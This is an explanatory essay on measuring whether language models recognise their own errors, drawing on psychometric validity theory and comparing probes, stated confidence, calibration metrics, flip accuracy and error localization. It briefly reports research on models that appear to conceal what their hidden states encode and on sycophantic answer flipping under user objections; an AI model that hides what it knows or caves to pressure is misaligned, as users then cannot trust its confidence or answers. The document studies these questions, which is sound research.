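# Convergent and discriminant validity for claims that a language model knows when it is wrong

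## What it means to say that a model knows it is wrong

Psychologists use two standards, convergent and discriminant validity, to judge measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different ways of measuring the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not merely track something else. Both standards apply to the common claim that a large language model "knows when it is wrong". Some researchers base this claim on a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, some on the model's stated confidence, and others on whether the model corrects itself. The results often conflict. In people, metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. In their review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the word for language models, and they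 cite studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models have it.

### One wrong answer

Suppose we give a model this problem. A crate holds 240 apples, of which 30% are bad. A grocer packs the good ones in boxes of 12 and sells each box for $9. How much money does the grocer take in? The right answer is $126, from 168 good apples in 14 boxes. The model writes that 30% of 240 is 72, calculates that 72 apples fill 6 boxes, and answers $54. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has treated the bad apples as the good ones.

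Five things might be true of this answer:

1. A classifier that sees the model's internal activity, and none of the text, marks the answer as probably wrong. Such a classifier is a correctness probe.
2. The model gives a confidence of 30% when someone asks for one. This is its stated confidence.
3. The model says "no" when someone shows it the $54 and asks whether that is correct. This yes-or-no verdict is a self-judgement.
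4. The model answers $126 when someone tells it to reconsider. A change of answer is a flip, here from wrong to right.
5. The model points to the first step when someone asks where the solution goes wrong. This is error localization.

Any of these can be true without the others. A model may reject the $54 and then offer $63, which is also wrong. It may reach the correct answer, $126, on the second try but, when asked what went wrong the first time, wrongly say the mistake was in the division.

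### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of computations called layers, which incorporate information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The lists of numbers along the way are called hidden states.

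A probe is a small, separate model that takes a language model's hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. To build a correctness probe, a researcher collects many of the language model's answers, labels each one right or wrong, and fits a weight to every number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe does not receive the text of the question or the answer.

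Token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token it wrote. The average over an answer measures how predictable that answer was to the model. An unusual phrase can lower the average as easily as a doubtful number.

Researchers usually compare confidence scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can do well on it even if the answers it gives 30% confidence are right half the time.

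*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these measures to the same 200 mathematics problems, which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, solved step by step. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.721 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true, 0.676 for log-probability and 0.674 for stated confidence. The model looks excellent at recognising its own errors if judged by the probe, but mediocre if judged by its stated confidence.

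### Five claims

The word "knows" covers at least five claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The hidden states carry information that separates wrong answers from right ones | A correctness probe succeeds on new answers |
| Reportable | The model's output conveys that the answer is wrong | Low stated confidence, or a negative self-judgement |
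| Used in behaviour | The information changes what the model does | The model revises, checks or declines to answer because of the error |
| Specific | The model identifies the fault | Error localization |
| Private | The model has information about its correctness that an outside observer lacks | The model's signals beat the judgement of an observer with the same question and answer |

A model may be unable to report information that a probe can decode from it. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, against 4.87 for right ones. They conclude that the model "conceals what it knows". That is too strong, because the stated confidence distinguishes right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.674, so it carries some of the information. The probe also had the advantage of training on 100 problems with right-or-wrong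 labels, so it could learn to detect a pattern that no later part of the model's computation uses.

A probe that detects an error in the context may carry no information about whether the model's own answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic chains, including the one from the apple problem, where a percentage is confused with its remainder. In all five model variants they tested, a linear probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe was near chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer.

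Information that a model can report need not affect its behaviour. A model can state 30% confidence in its answer of $54 and still not change it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a mind into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down that starts, continues or stops an activity. Either can exist without the other. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. A language model would fit that description if its hidden states registered an error but its answer stayed the same.

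Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether monitoring or control has failed. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but later recalled 49% of the items. The students may have misjudged how well they had learned the items (a failure of monitoring), or judged correctly and stopped studying anyway (a failure of control).

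A model's failure to correct an answer is also weak evidence that it missed the error. When Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B retry every problem, accuracy fell from 60% to 57%. When they had it retry only the problems it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose to just 61%, so the model corrected almost none of its errors even though the experimenters had identified them all. A successful correction can mislead too, because a model that samples another answer may get it right without detecting an error. Twelve random attempts per problem included at least one right answer for 88% of problems.

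A model that solves the apple problem again from scratch and gets $126 has also not found the fault in its first attempt, and it may never have compared the two attempts. Improving the answer therefore does not settle whether the claim of specificity is true.

A specific diagnosis does not have to rely on private information, since any careful reader can find the faulty first step in the text. Yuan and colleagues tried to rule out textual clues by comparing the probe with a text classifier on the first reasoning step alone. The probe scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.59. But the classifier uses word frequencies and cannot check a sum, so the gap may reflect its weakness more than any information hidden from readers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the ordinary setting, where a model generates its own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible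 answer matched or beat hidden-state probes.

The same study used a task that removes such clues. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model is given a candidate for its final position. The wrong candidates are the true endpoints of other paths, so the candidate alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a control with access only to the candidate scored exactly 0.500. A probe reached 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to work out silently. This is better evidence that the hidden states contain the result of a computation, but it is not evidence of privileged access, because an observer with the list of moves can also trace the path.

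### Constructs and the relations around them

A marker can check whether an answer is wrong but not whether the model knows it is wrong, so a high AUROC alone cannot show that the model knows. In psychology, an unobserved property of this kind is called a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea in full, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Here the attribute is a model's knowledge that its own answer is wrong.

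Their main example applies well to language models. Suppose scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Once someone claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further results can then support or weaken each interpretation. Test X also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The positive correlations fit the anxiety interpretation, and the near-zero ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

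Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. The network links observable quantities to one another, constructs to observables, and constructs to other constructs, and some of these links must involve observables. For a model's knowledge of its errors, a plausible network would predict that stated confidence falls when the probe signals an error, that the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones when it judges its own answers, and that answers flip from wrong to right more often than the reverse. The signal should also persist when the question stays the same and only the answer varies.

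People who accept different nomological networks will interpret the same result differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Much of the dispute over language models has this form. A researcher who uses "knows" to mean that the information is decodable will accept a successful probe as sufficient evidence, but one who requires the model to act on the information will not.

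When two tests of one construct do not correlate as expected, the correlation alone does not show whether the first test is faulty, the second is faulty, or they measure different things. In people, judgements of how easy an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows an item one cannot currently recall do not correlate highly. Nelson and Narens suggest that these judgements may monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. Low agreement between a probe and a model's stated confidence could likewise mean that the two measure different things.

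### Reliability, convergence and discrimination

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. An unreliable measure cannot be expected to agree with other measures. Asking a model twice for its confidence in the same answer tests reliability, while comparing its confidence with a probe's output tests convergent validity. Comparing stated confidence with self-judgement falls somewhere between, since both are replies to a question about the answer and may share the same response biases.

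Every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Goel and colleagues asked models for confidence in a structured format and found that the replies collapsed to the two ends of the scale, with indistinguishable error rates at each end. The format may have produced that pattern regardless of what the models' hidden states contained.

Discriminant validity is the less familiar requirement, and a measure can fail it by correlating too highly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used a similar method, so there was little evidence of a separate social intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,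 describes a similar failure in work on AI benchmarks, where the "capabilities" that statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for the size of the language model.

When a probe seems to detect that a model knows it is wrong, the obvious alternative explanation is that the probe detects question difficulty. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that measured only difficulty would still predict correctness across a mixed set of questions. Yuan and colleagues checked this by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.481 on wrong solutions and 0.278 on right ones, a gap that difficulty cannot explain. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 0.502 and 0.454. Difficulty could still explain that result, because the gap is small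 and only 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick holds that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to a score, not of the test that produced it. On this view, which came to dominate psychological testing, probes and stated confidence are not valid or invalid in themselves; only interpretations of their scores are. Messick applies this to any summary of consistent behaviour, including scores for objects and institutions, so the principle is not restricted to people. An interpretation can go wrong in two ways. The measure may be too narrow for the construct, as when a probe's success is treated as evidence of everything people mean by "knows", or it may pick up something irrelevant, such as difficulty or a habit of giving extreme numbers.

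Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure. The researcher writes out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions behind them, then collects evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. For example, inferring "this model knows when it is wrong" from "this probe has an AUROC of 0.95" assumes that the probe would work on other kinds of question, that it tracks correctness and not difficulty, and that the model itself makes some use of what the probe reads.

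The assumption about other questions has already failed in a related case. Herrmann and Levinstein reconstructed two other researchers' method for training probes to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it to a different language model. On a set of common facts, the new probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences, even after the probes had trained on other negations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore argue that a belief-like internal representation should be accurate, stay coherent across logically related sentences, take the same form across subjects, and help determine the model's output.

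As Kane argues, more ambitious claims need more support, and support for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. Cizek goes further in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objecting to the word "validity" being used for both interpretation and use. An engineer who wants an alarm for bad answers can rely on a probe that tracks only question difficulty, provided it catches enough errors with a tolerable rate of false alarms. The same probe would not support the claim that the model knows its answer is wrong.

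## What AUROC, flip accuracy and error localization each measure

Researchers summarise the evidence about a model's errors with different metrics, which can lead to different conclusions even when calculated from the same answers by the same model. The following invented example shows how.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly. An error flag, which could be a probe with a cut-off or the model's own judgement, marks 240 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones. The model then reconsiders the 310 flagged answers.

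| First answer | Not flagged | Flagged and kept | Flagged and changed to a right answer | Flagged and changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 700 right | 630 | 21 | – | 49 |

Accuracy rises from 70.0% to 71.1%. Each solution has six steps. When asked for the first faulty step in each of the 240 flagged wrong solutions, the model identifies it in 48.

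### AUROC

For a score that should be higher on errors, AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one:

AUROC = P(the wrong answer scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

AUROC is calculated over pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for mistakes in the calls that models make to outside software, gives the first term, which is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher. A yes-or-no flag produces many ties, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts each tie as one half. In the example, the flag marks 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so only the wrong answer is flagged in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. In another 26%, both answers are flagged or neither is. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

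Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of wrong answers, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing models with different error rates. But it doesn't reflect precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which a user would care about. Suppose a better model gets 970 of the 1,000 questions right and the flag works at the same rates. The flag then catches 24 of the 30 errors and also marks 97 right answers. AUROC is still 0.85, but only 20% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 77% before. The area under the precision-recall curve falls when precision drops like this, but its chance level is the error rate, so it needs adjusting before it is used to compare models.

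AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, including ones nobody would use. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), which looks for errors by comparing compressed copies of a model, adds a partial AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 0.2. It also plots risk against coverage, which shows the error rate when the model answers only the questions it is most certain about. In the example, answering only the 690 unflagged questions cuts the error rate from 30% to 8.7%.

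AUROC depends on how the answers are graded as well as on question difficulty, which researchers can control for by calculating AUROC within each question. Suppose an automatic scorer wrongly rejects 70 right answers because they are long-winded. The measured AUROC rises to 0.92 if these are the 70 right answers that were flagged, and falls to 0.77 if they are 70 of the unflagged ones. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that two scoring rules with the same number of labelling mistakes can distort AUROC differently, because the effect depends on where the mistakes fall in the ranking.

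### Calibration error and the Brier score

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be perfect even when the confidence values are badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the values. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

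ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the model in the example states 30% confidence in every flagged answer and 90% in every other answer. The flagged answers are right 22.6% of the time and the others 91.3%, so ECE is 0.31 × 0.074 + 0.69 × 0.013 = 0.032, which is good calibration. But a model that stated 70% for all 1,000 answers would get a perfect ECE of 0, with an AUROC of 0.5. ECE has no chance level in the usual sense, since a model can get the best possible score even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

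ECE also depends on the bins. If all 1,000 answers go into one bin, the overconfidence on flagged answers partly cancels the underconfidence on the rest, and ECE drops to 0.014. Dai and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond 0–100* that the problem is worse when models use only a few confidence values, because most bins are then empty and a small change in the number of bins can move many answers across a boundary. They use ten bins by default. *One Model, Two Precisions* uses fifteen and first adjusts the confidence values to fit a separate set of questions, so comparing ECE between the two studies tells us little.

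The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. When answers are grouped by their exact confidence value, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. (Forecasters call this term "reliability", which is unrelated to reliability in psychometrics.) Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it depends only on how often the model is right. In the example, calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.002 − 0.101 + 0.210 = 0.111.

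If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. That is 0.21 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%. The 90% model scores better than the 0.111 in the example, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Comparing Brier scores across models therefore mixes differences in accuracy with differences in how well their confidence reflects whether each answer is right, unless the paper reports the terms separately.

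### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

AUROC also has this problem to some degree. Errors on an easy task may be easier to detect, so a model can get a higher AUROC on one task than another even if it monitors itself equally well on both. Psychologists developed meta-d′ to deal with this.

The measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes a choice between two alternatives, such as whether a statement is true or false. Each statement produces some internal evidence, which varies around a higher average for true statements than for false ones. The observer answers "true" when the evidence passes a criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

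d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements the observer calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements the observer calls true. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0. The criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures the observer's general tendency to favour one answer.

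Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings the researcher actually sees. Since meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, one can be divided by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 0 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means it reflects all the evidence behind the answer. Liu and colleagues explain that a value above 1 means confidence reflects information that did not contribute to the answer. Some researchers use the difference between the same two quantities instead of their ratio, and call it M-diff.

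The 1,000 answers have no M-ratio because the questions had more than two possible answers, as the model's replacement of 120 wrong answers with other wrong answers shows. Suppose the questions were instead true-or-false, half of them true, and the model got 350 right in each half. Then d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.3) = 1.05. An ideal observer with that sensitivity who flagged 70 right answers would catch only about 63 of the 300 wrong ones. Catching 240 while still flagging 70 right answers requires a meta-d′ of about 3.5, which gives an M-ratio of about 3.4.

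That result would be very odd on a true-or-false question, because anyone who can tell that an answer is wrong also knows the right one. Reversing all 310 flagged answers would raise accuracy to 87%. On an open-ended question, a model can recognise a bad answer without having a better one, so the same AUROC of 0.85 can be unremarkable.

### The dispute over AUROC and M-ratio

The best evidence for using meta-d′ comes from Servajean and Servajean. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while M-ratio did not, which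 suggests that the tasks differed in difficulty but each model's self-monitoring stayed about the same.

In one comparison, Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task. Both differences were statistically significant. Ranking the two by AUROC alone would have put DeepSeek ahead on self-monitoring, although its advantage was largely due to the sentiment task being easier for it.

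This case rests on tasks with two possible answers, unlike most questions people ask language models. A researcher can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives for open-ended answers, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. This forces M-ratio close to 1, and the remaining differences reflect how widely confidence varies among right answers compared with wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally relabelled answers this way but later withdrew the M-ratio results. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that the assumptions may fail outside two-way tasks, and note recent evidence that M-ratio is not entirely independent of d′ even where it applies.

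Cacioli replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The denominator H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence, and the numerator I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives a ratio of 0. Small samples push the estimate above 0, so Cacioli measures this bias by shuffling the confidence values and subtracts it. The flag in the example scores about 0.40. The measure works for questions of any format, but it doesn't correct for how easy the model's errors are to spot, and that correction was the main reason for wanting M-ratio.

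The study covers 224,000 answers to factual questions from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and uses average token log-probability as confidence. Its conclusions changed twice, and later papers describe its "inverted rankings" in different ways. In the second version, from July 2026, the inversion was between accuracy and how informative a model's confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Mistral-7B was the least accurate model and had the most informative confidence, while Gemma-2-9B was the most accurate and had the least informative. AUROC and the new measure ranked the models identically.

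Then Cacioli found that the automatic scorer had been marking long but correct answers as wrong, which penalised the most verbose model. With corrected labels, the correlation between accuracy and informativeness shrank to −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other, and Cacioli dropped the claim. When people checked a sample, 18.4% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were right, and this rate varied across models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences in the ranking are still unreliable.

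The correction strengthened the finding that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about. Llama-3-8B-Base went from 47.8% accuracy to 74.0%. Gemma-2-9B gained less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, but remained more accurate because it started higher.

M-ratio can also be unstable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit numerical precision and in a compressed format of roughly 5 bits.

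| Domain | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

AUROC ranked the four domains in the same order both times (rank correlation 1.00), while M-ratio moved arts from last place to first. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for M-ratio, but the published values give −0.20, which doesn't change the conclusion. Most of the instability comes from dividing meta-d′ by a small d′. In arts, d′ fell from 0.891 to 0.559 while meta-d′ rose from 0.540 to 0.862. Several other d′ values were below 0.5, where M-ratio is known to be unreliable.

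This is weaker evidence for AUROC than a correlation of 1.00 suggests. There are only four domains, and at 16-bit precision the top three are within 0.012 of one another, so a slightly different set of questions could easily have reordered them. The study also used M-ratio on open-ended questions, a practice Cacioli later rejected. It shows that M-ratio was a poor choice for this job, but not that M-ratio fails on two-way tasks with a large d′ and thousands of trials, like those Servajean and Servajean used.

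For open-ended questions, AUROC is the safer measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A higher AUROC does not establish that one model monitors itself better than another, because the two may make different kinds of error. On a two-way task, M-ratio can help distinguish better self-monitoring from a difference in the kinds of error, provided d′ is not too small.

### The effect of the confidence scale

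The scale a model uses to report its confidence can also change the result. Dai and Wang asked six models for their confidence on the usual scale of 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

They then varied the scale. For all six models, and for a seventh added as a check, a scale of 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than 0 to 100. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Accuracy on the questions barely changed. A scale of 60 to 100 did much worse, lowering GPT-5.2's M-ratio to 0.69.

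Dai and Wang's cut-off for high confidence may explain part of why models seem to express their uncertainty better on a 20-point scale. They convert every reply to a number between 0 and 1 and count it as high confidence if it exceeds a fixed cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the scale of 0 to 100 but 0.875 on the scale of 60 to 100, so at the 0.9 cut-off the same reply counts as high confidence on the first scale and low on the second. On scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, only the top mark passes either cut-off.

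Their M-ratio also has the weakness that Cacioli identified. They calculate d′ and meta-d′ with the same formula, from the shares of right and wrong answers that receive high confidence, and only the cut-offs differ. The example of 1,000 answers has one cut-off, so both would be z(0.9) − z(0.2) = 2.12 and the M-ratio would be 1. The experiment is good evidence that scale design changes measured sensitivity, but weaker evidence that 0 to 20 is the best scale or that an M-ratio of 0.95 means GPT-5.2 uses nearly all the information it has.

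### Flip accuracy

Flip accuracy has no agreed definition. The model in the example changed 229 answers. Counting every change away from a wrong answer as a success gives a flip accuracy of 180/229, or 79%. Counting only changes that end in a right answer gives 60/229, or 26%. Also excluding the 120 changes from one wrong answer to another from the total gives 60/109, or 55%. A paper that reports "79% flip accuracy" without a definition could therefore be describing a model that corrects only 26% of the answers it changes.

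Papers on self-correction often report related quantities under other names. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) defines RecoveryRate as the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and HarmRate as the share of initially right answers that become wrong. *S²R* (2025) calls these the incorrect-to-correct and correct-to-incorrect rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls the first the Critique Score and replaces the second with the Confidence Level, which is the probability of keeping a right answer and doesn't involve any stated confidence. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the Critique Score and Confidence Level to repeated rounds of revision.

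Other papers divide by a different total. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts each kind of change as a share of all answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) first calculates the flip rate, the share of challenges after which a model revises its answer, and then splits the flips by whether the first answer was right.

| What counts | Calculation | Result | Used in |
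|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that start from a wrong answer | 180/229 | 79% | One version of flip accuracy |
| Flips that end in a right answer | 60/229 | 26% | One version of flip accuracy |
| Changes of correctness in the right direction | 60/109 | 55% | One version of flip accuracy |
| All flips, as a share of reconsidered answers | 229/310 | 74% | *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* |
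| Wrong answers that become right | 60/300 | 20% | *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, *S²R*, *Confidence v.s. Critique* |
| Right answers that become wrong | 49/700 | 7% | *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, *S²R* |
| Right answers that stay right | 651/700 | 93% | *Confidence v.s. Critique* |
| Wrong-to-right changes, as a share of all answers | 60/1,000 | 6% | *Refining Over Resampling* |

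The rates that start from a known first answer have a useful property, which *Confidence v.s. Critique* sets out. Accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the two scores:

accuracy after = accuracy before × Confidence Level + (1 − accuracy before) × Critique Score

For the example, this is 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.711. The formula also explains why good models often gain nothing from revising. With the same two scores, a model that starts at 95% accuracy would fall to 89.4%, because it has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix. Revising lowers accuracy for any model with these scores that starts above about 74%. Accuracy can therefore drop even when a model is nearly three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

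Chance-level flip accuracy depends on which answers the model reconsiders. In the example, 77% of the flagged answers were wrong, so a model that changed flagged answers at random would score about 77% on the first version of flip accuracy. The model scored 79%, which is only slightly better. It changed 75% of the flagged wrong answers and 70% of the flagged right ones, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from which answers were flagged.

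The 55% is harder to judge because it could be slightly above chance or far below it, depending on what the flag detects. If a model drew a fresh answer to every question, without learning anything from the first, changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong would be equally common on average, and the chance level would be 50%. But the model reconsiders only flagged answers. If the probability of a flag depended only on whether the answer was right, fresh draws would produce eight helpful changes for every harmful one, which would raise the chance level to 89%. If the flag only picked out hard questions, the chance level would stay at 50%.

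An experimenter can also rule out harmful flips by design. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) included a condition in which GPT-3.5 retried only the answers that a perfect checker had marked wrong. With the help of worked examples of past mistakes, it fixed 46.55% of them. It changed no right answers to wrong ones because it never retried a right answer. The result measures the model's ability to find a better answer once the checker has found the error.

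Models sometimes change their answers at random, so a flip after a user objects doesn't by itself show that the model reconsidered. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore compare each reply with a control in which they delete the user's objection. Their wider criticism is that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish a model that corrects itself from one that caves in. Across eleven models, the rankings under objections that asserted the opposite answer were almost unrelated to the rankings under objections that merely expressed doubt.

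Accuracy can also limit the flip rate directly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) looks at multiple-choice answers that change when the options are reordered. With K options and accuracy A, the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − A), so a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. A more accurate model may look steadier for this reason alone. In that study, flip rate and accuracy still had a rank correlation of −0.881 among cases where the limit had no effect, so the limit did not fully explain the relationship.

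### Error localization

Localization accuracy is the share of wrong solutions in which the model correctly identifies the first faulty step. In the example it is 48/240, or 20%. Picking one of six steps at random would be right in 40 solutions on average, or 17%. Random guessing would get 48 or more right about one time in ten, so this result is weak evidence that the model can locate its errors better than chance.

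The chance level for error localization depends on the length of the solution. Random guessing finds the first error 5% of the time in a twenty-step solution, so 20% accuracy would be impressive. The chance level also depends on where errors usually occur. If a quarter of all first errors were in step two, a model could get 25% by always naming step two, without reading the solution. A fair comparison needs this kind of fixed guess as a baseline, as well as a random one.

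Localization accuracy also depends on which solutions are counted. Dividing by all 300 wrong solutions gives 16%, because the 60 that were not flagged count as failures. Neither figure includes the 70 correct solutions that were flagged, so localization accuracy does not fall even if the model confidently names a faulty step in each of them.

Some studies instead ask for a verdict on every step, and accuracy can then be high even if the model finds no errors. Suppose each of the 300 wrong solutions has exactly one faulty step. Then 5,700 of the 6,000 steps in the 1,000 solutions are sound, and a model that calls every step sound has an accuracy of 95%. *LUCID* (2026) found that several methods designed to maximise accuracy detected no unsound steps. Prompting for self-correction gave an accuracy of 85.7% but found only 20% of the unsound steps. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success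 rates on sound and unsound steps, was 56.0%, where chance is 50%.

### Disagreement by arithmetic

Suppose the flag in the example comes from a probe, and a researcher chooses a stricter cut-off without changing the probe or the model. The flag now marks 120 wrong answers and no right ones, and its AUROC drops from 0.85 to 0.70. If the model again fixes a quarter of the flagged wrong answers, it corrects 30 and spoils none. Accuracy after revision is then 73.0%, which is higher than with the original cut-off despite the lower AUROC.

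A change in skill at the task can have a similar effect. A stronger model with the original flag might fix 180 of the 240 wrong answers instead of 60, and reach 83.1% even if it made the same 49 right answers wrong. The AUROC would still be 0.85. Both models recognise errors equally well, but the stronger one is better at solving the problems. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities.

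Measures can also share a formula but have different targets. For example, Goel and colleagues calculated two AUROCs for one probe, one for detecting planted errors and one for predicting failure. They counted a failure only when the model got the problem wrong with the planted error and right without it, so the second target also depended on whether the model could recover from the error.

A low correlation between two of these measures is therefore poor evidence against convergent validity until someone has checked that they cover the same answers, use comparable cut-offs and require the same skills. Reporting the counts in the first table of this section would make much of that checking possible. Readers can calculate all three versions of flip accuracy from those counts, which they can't recover from a single figure such as "79%".

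## Testing the measures against each other with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose a probe's scores and a model's stated confidence correlate at 0.36 across the same answers. The correlation alone doesn't show that both measure the model's knowledge of its errors, because something else that affects both, such as question difficulty, could produce it. Campbell and Fiske proposed comparing such a correlation with others from the same data. To build a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other.

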